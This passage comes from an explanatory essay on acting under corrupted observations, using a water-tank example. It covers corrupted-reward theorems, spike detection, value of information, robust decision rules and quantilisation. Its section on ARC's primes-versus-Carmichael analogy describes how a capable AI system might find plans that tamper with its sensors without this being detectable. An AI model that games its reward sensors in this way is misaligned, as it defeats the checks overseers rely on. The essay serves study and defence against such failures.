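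(*M* − *G*) + [(*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*)] = *M* − *m*

so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more. Choosing the original world that makes *M* − *m* largest gives the *no-free-lunch theorem*: if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no way of acting has a worst-case regret below half of the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward need not be related to the true one. The theorem covers the worst case, so the robot can still consider the mirror world unlikely. But it must get that belief from something other than its rewards, just as the operator in the tank example started with odds of 60:35:5.

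### Observing a state from elsewhere

Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are ten places, at most two of them have corrupt rewards, and the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes. It visits all ten and settles where it expects the highest true reward. In one of the worlds that fit its observations, that place has a true reward of 0.1 and another has a true reward of 1, so the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step from then on. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen even to an agent that uses Bayes' rule and cares only about true reward.

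The agent can observe a place's reward only while it is there. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every observation of the shower's reward is corrupt, and the agent never sees evidence that contradicts them. *Decoupled* feedback remedies this by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

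Suppose there are two places, each with a value of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the observations an agent makes there. If the agent can observe only the value of the place it is in, and it sees 0 at the first and 1 at the second, the true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. In the last two cases, one observation is corrupt. If the agent can observe both values from each place, and it sees 0 and 1 from both, the true values must be 0 and 1, because any other values would require both places to be corrupt.

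More generally, suppose at most *q* places corrupt the agent's observations. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places. With *q* = 2, five viewpoints are enough, because at least three are correct and outvote the rest, as in voting among sensors. The agent needs both the limit on corrupt places and these viewpoints, because if every viewpoint could be corrupt in a consistent way, the mirror-world argument would apply again.

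The assumption suits sensor faults that depend on where the agent is. It suits a biased informant less well, because the informant may have the same bias wherever the agent goes. When an agent learns by watching an expert, the expert's actions mostly reveal the value of states within easy reach. So a robot that misperceives people in the shower may get no evidence about the shower from anywhere else.

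An agent without a second viewpoint can sometimes rely on an assumption about the truth instead. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt ones stand out as spikes. In the original tank, suppose the water can't rise or fall by more than 10 cm an hour, and four hourly readings are 180, 183, 240 and 188 cm. The 240 has the most conflicts, because it conflicts with all three of the others, and removing it leaves a consistent series.

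They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares where the true reward rose towards one corner and two squares showed a falsely high reward. An ordinary learning program went to a false square and collected a true reward of 48. The program that looked for spikes collected 64, the same as a program given the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many practice runs. These were toy problems, designed so that the corruption would appear as spikes. In the tank, a falsifier who raised the readings by 5 cm an hour would create no conflicts, and a burst pipe could make an accurate reading look corrupt.

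### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Tampering and success can produce the same readings, but the causes differ. If the tank is safe, the sensors agree because they all respond to the same water, whereas staged readings agree because someone designed them to. The probes that Roger and colleagues trained relied on finding traces of this difference inside a model that predicts the readings. It is much harder to say whether such traces could always be found.

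ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, explores this question with an analogy from number theory. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. The *Fermat test* checks whether a number *n* is prime without looking for its divisors:

1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Find the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*.
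3. Pass *n* if the remainder is *a*.

For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. The number 15 isn't prime, and it fails with *a* = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, called *Carmichael numbers*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A product *n* of different primes passes for every *a* if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

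In the analogy, a prime is an honest success, a Carmichael number is successful tampering, and the Fermat test is a set of sensors that both can satisfy. Carmichael numbers are rare, so the test works well on random numbers. But if someone uses it to search for a prime with a further property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for plans that produce good sensor readings may find tampering if the real task is hard enough, even if tampering almost never happens by chance.

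Better tests exist, such as the *Rabin-Miller test*, which quickly shows that Carmichael numbers aren't prime. If *n* is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1, so the test looks for any others. With 561, the number 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

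ARC hoped that, in general, an efficient method can tell apart any two sufficiently different mechanisms that can produce the same output. The author knew of no clear counterexample, but this is weak evidence because the claim covers an enormous range of systems and nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely. The author guessed a 20% chance that some formal version is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

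Even if a good test exists, someone still has to find it. People knew the Fermat test long before they found an efficient test without its blind spot in the 1970s, and the first test does not obviously lead to the second. Similarly, training could produce a system that predicts sensor readings very well but has no way to tell tampering from success. Asking such a system for an honest answer would not help, because it could not distinguish the two. Better tools for inspecting its internals would not help either if no efficient test existed.

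ARC considers making the sensors so hard to fool that doing the real task is easier than tampering. It regards this as plausible but fragile, since only the strength of the defences would stop a capable system that searched for ways to tamper. A less demanding version would make the sensors just hard enough to fool that nobody could do it by accident. Successful tampering would then require a plan aimed at it, and the part of the system that proposes plans might contain detectable signs of that aim, even if the part that predicts readings did not. It is unclear whether it would, because a planner might find plans that work without distinguishing why they work.

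## How should an agent act when it cannot trust its picture?

An operator with conflicting readings may have to decide whether to run the pump before anyone finds the fault. Suppose an overflow would cost 100, pumping costs 10 and always prevents an overflow, and the chance of an overflow today without pumping is 20%. Not pumping then has an expected cost of 20, so an operator with no further information should pump. At these costs, pumping is the better choice whenever the chance of an overflow without it is above 10%.

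### The value of information

Suppose a perfect gauge shows "high" exactly when the tank would overflow. The operator then pumps only on those days, and the expected cost falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The *value of information* is the amount saved, here 8, and the operator should pay up to that much for a day's use of the gauge.

An imperfect gauge can also be worth having. Suppose the gauge is right 90% of the time, whether or not the tank would overflow. It would then show "high" on 26% of days and "low" on 74%. The next table splits the expected cost of each action between the two readings.

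| Action | Cost from "high" days | Cost from "low" days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pump | 2.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Never pump | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Pump only on "high" | 2.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

Taking the smaller number in each column can never give a larger total than using the same row for both. The statistician I. J. Good used the general form of this argument in 1967 to prove that an agent should never expect to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof. The observation has no value if the same action is best whatever the agent observes. For example, if the gauge is right only 60% of the time, a "low" reading still leaves a 14% chance of an overflow, so the operator pumps anyway. At these costs, the gauge has to be right more than about 69% of the time to be useful.

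Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less, if each is correct for its own evidence. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Good also applied his proof to evidence the agent already has. Consulting a record is an observation, so an operator should read the logbook if doing so takes almost no effort.

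*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem is false as usually stated, and examines the assumptions behind its proof. One assumption is that looking does not affect the outcome. If the operator has to lean on the float to read the dial, the observation may cause the trouble it was meant to prevent. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the result to cases where the agent is not certain what it observed, such as when it glimpses the dial in poor light.

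Good's proof also calculates the expected loss from the agent's own probabilities, so an agent with false assumptions about its gauge may expect to gain from a reading that will harm it.

### What noise does to a source

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. He called source A more informative than source B if, for every decision, an agent with A can achieve any pattern of expected losses that it could achieve with B. He proved that this holds whenever B is a noisy copy of A, now called a *garbling* of A.

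Suppose interference on the cable reverses one in ten of the 90% gauge's readings at random. The control room's reading is then right only 82% of the time, and the operator's expected cost rises from 4.6 to about 6.7. An operator with the clean reading could reproduce this noise by rolling a ten-sided die and reversing the reading whenever the die showed a 1. The operator can therefore achieve with the clean reading anything achievable with the noisy one, so adding noise can never make a source more useful to an agent that knows how the source behaves.

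Conversely, if A is at least as useful as B for every decision, then B is a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell proved this only for two possible world states. Other mathematicians extended the result to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended it to those with infinitely many. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short modern proof.

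Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked in this way, because which one is better depends on what the operator stands to lose. For example, one gauge might catch every overflow but also show "high" on half of the safe days, giving an expected cost of 6. Another might never raise a false alarm but miss a quarter of the overflows, giving an expected cost of 6.5. If an overflow cost 40 instead of 100, the first gauge's expected cost would still be 6, but the second's would fall to 3.5.

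### Recognised and unrecognised errors

A gauge wired backwards shows "low" when the tank would overflow and "high" when it would not. An operator who knows about the wiring can use it as well as a perfect gauge, but relying on it is disastrous for an operator who doesn't know. The next table gives the expected loss for several gauges.

| Gauge | Operator knows how it behaves | Operator trusts it completely |
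|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 2 |
| Right 90% of the time | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Right 60% of the time | 10 | 12.4 |
| Stuck at "high" | 10 | 10 |
| Stuck at "low" | 10 | 20 |
| Inverted | 2 | 28 |

An operator who knows how the gauge behaves has an expected cost of at most 10, because they can ignore the gauge and pump. That limit no longer holds if they trust the gauge when they shouldn't. For example, a gauge stuck at "low" gives no useful information, and trusting it doubles the cost.

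Unrecognised error does harm only if it changes what the agent does. An operator who trusts a gauge stuck at "high" pumps every day, as they would have done without a gauge. An operator who believes that the 90% gauge is perfect pumps on the same days as one who knows its real accuracy. If an agent can't investigate every doubt, it should start with errors that would change an important decision.

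Suppose the operator knows that the gauge is either perfect or stuck at "low", but not which. Following it leads to a loss of 2 if it is perfect and 20 if it is stuck, so following it is better than always pumping as long as the chance that it is stuck is below about 44%. A modest suspicion is therefore not enough reason to ignore the gauge.

### Rules for doubted models

The 44% comes from applying expected utility to a wider set of hypotheses. The operator adds "the gauge is stuck" to the model, gives it a probability and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. If the chance that the gauge is stuck is 30%, following the gauge costs 7.4 on average. This is the natural rule for an agent that can list the ways its model might fail and estimate how likely each is. The list may still omit what is actually wrong, and the probabilities may be little more than guesses.

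*Worst-case choice*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, needs no probabilities for the hypotheses. The agent works out the expected loss from each action under every hypothesis in a set, and picks the action whose highest expected loss is lowest. Following the gauge could lead to a loss of 20, while always pumping leads to a loss of 10 under either hypothesis, so the operator pumps, even if the gauge is almost certainly working.

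The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule in which less plausible hypotheses count for less. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a general version from axioms about rational preference. In its most convenient form, the value of an action *a* is

V(*a*) = min over *p* of { E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)] + λ × min over *m* in *M* of D(*p*‖*m*) }

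The terms are:

- *M*, the set of models that the agent takes seriously
- *p*, any probability distribution over world states, including ones that no theory supports
- E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)], the expected utility of the action if *p* were correct
- D(*p*‖*m*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between *p* and a model, which the agent calculates for whichever model in *M* is closest to *p*
- λ, a positive number that sets how heavily the agent penalises that divergence, so a high λ means more trust in the models

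For each action, the agent finds the distribution that gives the worst outcome, but adds a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from every model in *M*. It then chooses the action with the highest V.

Suppose the 90% gauge shows "low". The operator's only model then gives a 2.7% chance of an overflow, so not pumping has an expected cost of 2.7. With λ = 50, the most damaging distribution gives an overflow a 17% chance, which raises the expected cost to 17. Subtracting the penalty of about 9 leaves 8. Pumping costs 10 under every distribution, so the operator still doesn't pump.

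| λ | Most damaging chance of overflow | Adjusted cost of not pumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2.7% | 2.7 | Don't pump |
| 100 | 7% | 4.5 | Don't pump |
| 50 | 17% | 8.0 | Don't pump |
| 40 | 25% | 10.6 | Pump |

With unlimited λ and several models, the formula becomes worst-case choice over *M*. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore see worst-case choice as the rule for an agent that doesn't know which of its models is right but doesn't fear that all of them are wrong. With a lower λ, the distributions outside *M* act as what they call a "protective belt". Orlando, in *When Models Are Wrong*, gives the example of a central banker who must set interest rates using useful but inevitably wrong models.

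This form of the rule protects against wrong probabilities but not against omissions. The divergence is infinite if *p* gives a positive probability to something the model rules out, so if every model in *M* gives a blocked drain zero probability, the operator will ignore blocked drains at any λ.

### Are these rules too cautious?

Critics usually object that worst-case choice is too cautious and depends on an arbitrary set of hypotheses, since the rule doesn't help in choosing them. If the operator's set includes the hypothesis that the tank will overflow today whatever the gauge shows, they will pump every day; without it, they may never pump.

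The rule can also give an agent a reason to avoid free evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under plausible theories of how they should choose. Suppose the operator knows that the chance of an overflow is 5%, so plans not to pump, at an expected cost of 5. Someone offers a free look at an old gauge whose accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. After either reading, the chance of an overflow could be anything from 0% to 100%, so an operator who guards against the worst case will pump. Looking would raise the cost from 5 to 10 whatever the gauge showed, so the operator would pay not to look. The problem disappears if the operator can commit in advance to ignoring the gauge, and the paper states that its result depends on how agents plan a sequence of decisions.

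The penalised rule partly answers the objection because it gives a hypothesis less weight the further it is from the agent's models, so the decision depends less on where the set ends. The agent still has to choose λ, but it can compare the distribution λ implies with its records. Suppose the level was actually high after only 3 of the last 100 "low" readings. A 17% chance of a high level after a "low" reading is then hard to believe, because it would produce three or fewer such cases less than once in 10,000 times. The operator should then use a higher λ. If the records held only ten "low" readings, all correct, 17% would still be a reasonable possibility.

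Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider less cautious rules, in which the agent calculates a penalised value for each model and then averages the results instead of taking the lowest. This keeps some protection against errors in each model without basing the decision only on the most pessimistic model. The agent must choose weights for the models, but these no longer represent the chance that each model is true, since the agent suspects that none of them is.

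Strong caution makes sense if it is cheap and the loss would be ruinous. If pumping cost 90 instead of 10, pumping every day as a precaution would cost almost as much as an overflow every day.

### Quantilisation

An agent is more likely to choose an option if an error makes it look better than it is. *Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, reduces this risk by having the agent choose at random among all the options that look good enough, rather than the one that looks best. Suppose 20 drain schedules look satisfactory, and one looks best only because it makes water splash the gauge. Picking at random among the 20 cuts an operator's chance of choosing the bad schedule from 100% to 5%.

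Everitt and colleagues prove a limit on the losses of such an agent in the corrupted-reward setting. They assume that the agent can stay wherever it likes, that only a few places have corrupt rewards, and that good places are common. Suppose one place in 1,000 is corrupt. The proof then works as follows:

1. The agent visits every place and keeps those with an observed reward of at least 0.968.
2. Under the assumption that good places are common, at least 32 places pass.
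3. The agent picks one of them at random and stays there. The chance that it picks the corrupt one is at most 1 in 32.
4. Otherwise its true reward is at least 0.968, so on average it gets at least about 0.94 per step.

The randomising agent's average loss is therefore at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for an agent that always takes whatever looks best. Randomising helps because corrupt places tend to be the ones a reward-seeking agent would choose, and it would not help if they were scattered at random.

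They also tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. A standard learning program spent almost all its time there and averaged a true reward of at most about 0.03. When four other squares had a genuine reward of 0.9, quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. The results varied widely between runs, because an agent that happens to pick the false square stays there.

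Quantilisation helps when a fault makes a few options look too good and there are many good alternatives. It doesn't help if a drifting gauge makes every option look safe. The agent also has to choose at random among places instead of routes, because if nine doors out of ten lead to the false square, a door chosen at random will usually lead there. Everitt and colleagues give a version for agents that cannot stay in one place, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and they consider this version unsuitable for practical use.

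### Fallbacks, reversible steps and independent checks

An agent can also change its plan to depend less on the doubtful part of its picture. It can switch to a *fallback mode*, a simpler way of acting that doesn't use the suspect source. It can take a step it can undo later, or get an independent check.

| Response | Suits | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback mode | A fault that the agent notices but can't repair in time | Nobody notices the fault, or the fallback uses the same source |
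| Reversible step | A model failure that later readings will reveal | Falsified readings hide the consequences |
| Independent check | Instrument failure or manipulation | The same cause affects the check |

For the tank, the fallback is to pump every day, which limits the cost to 10 however bad the gauge is. But something has to trigger the fallback, and a gauge stuck at a plausible value may never do so. A fallback can also be dangerous if people aren't ready for it, as when the aircraft near Perpignan lost its automatic trim. An adversary who knows the trigger may be able to force the agent into its fallback.

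A reversible step is valuable if better information is on its way. Suppose that opening an emergency drain costs 1 and holds the water back for an hour, and a colleague will measure the level with a steel tape within that hour. The operator then pumps only if necessary, and the expected total cost is 1 + 2 = 3. If nobody is coming, the operator faces the same decision an hour later, and the total cost is 11. Reversible steps suit model failure because an accurate gauge will show that the water isn't behaving as expected. They are much less useful against someone who replays old readings, because the operator won't see that the step has failed.

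The value of an independent check depends on how much the operator doubts the gauge. If the gauge has a 30% chance of being stuck at "low" and is otherwise perfect, the best plan without a check is to follow it, with an expected loss of 7.4. A tape measurement adds a loss of 1 each time but is needed only when the gauge shows "low", and it reduces the total expected loss to about 2.9. If the operator suspects the model instead, measuring the level again may be the wrong check, since they would learn more from the flow through the drain.

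These responses work well together. An operator who has time can take a reversible step, use the delay to run a check, and keep the fallback for when neither is possible.

### Acting under total deception

All these methods rely on something the agent can trust, such as a steel tape or a limit on how many places are corrupt. In 1641 the philosopher René Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived. An agent in that position has nothing trustworthy to guide its choice, and by the no-free-lunch theorem it can't find a way of acting that avoids a large worst-case loss.

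An agent that cannot trust its picture can still reason from the cases in which its choice makes a difference. Suppose a gauge shows "high", and the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the reading is genuine and a 99% chance of total deception. If the reading is genuine, pumping costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, a gain of 90. Under total deception, the operator has no reason to expect either action to do better. If the two actions are equal in that case, only the genuine case affects the comparison, and pumping has the higher expected value by 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. The operator should pump, even while believing that deception is 99% likely.

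The argument gives some guidance to an agent that would otherwise have none. It also works however small the chance that a reading is genuine, so the agent doesn't have to estimate that chance. If the agent gave up, it would lose the chance to succeed in the cases where acting sensibly could work, and would gain nothing in the others.

Its weak point is the assumption that the actions are equal under deception. Having no reason to prefer either action doesn't mean that they are equally good. If pumping were worse by only 1 on average under deception, the expected loss of 0.99 would outweigh the gain of 0.9. Most deceivers also want a particular result, and whoever falsified the gauge may have chosen "high" to make the operator pump, perhaps to flood a neighbour's field. The reading would then be a reason not to pump.

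A defender of the argument can reply that an operator who knows what the deceiver wants, or even what pumping costs, is not totally deceived. That is correct, but the argument then applies to very few cases, since almost everyone who worries about deception thinks they know something. Choices can also matter inside a deception. A person in an experience machine can still suffer, so cases of deception can't be ignored just because the person's beliefs about the outside world are false.

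The argument is therefore best used to break a tie. An agent that knows anything about how a deception would work should include the deception as a hypothesis and weigh the consequences as usual. An operator who suspects that every reading is false still has a good reason to lower the steel tape into the water. If the tape is also part of the deception, the operator has probably lost only a few minutes, and if it isn't, they have a source to check the others against.
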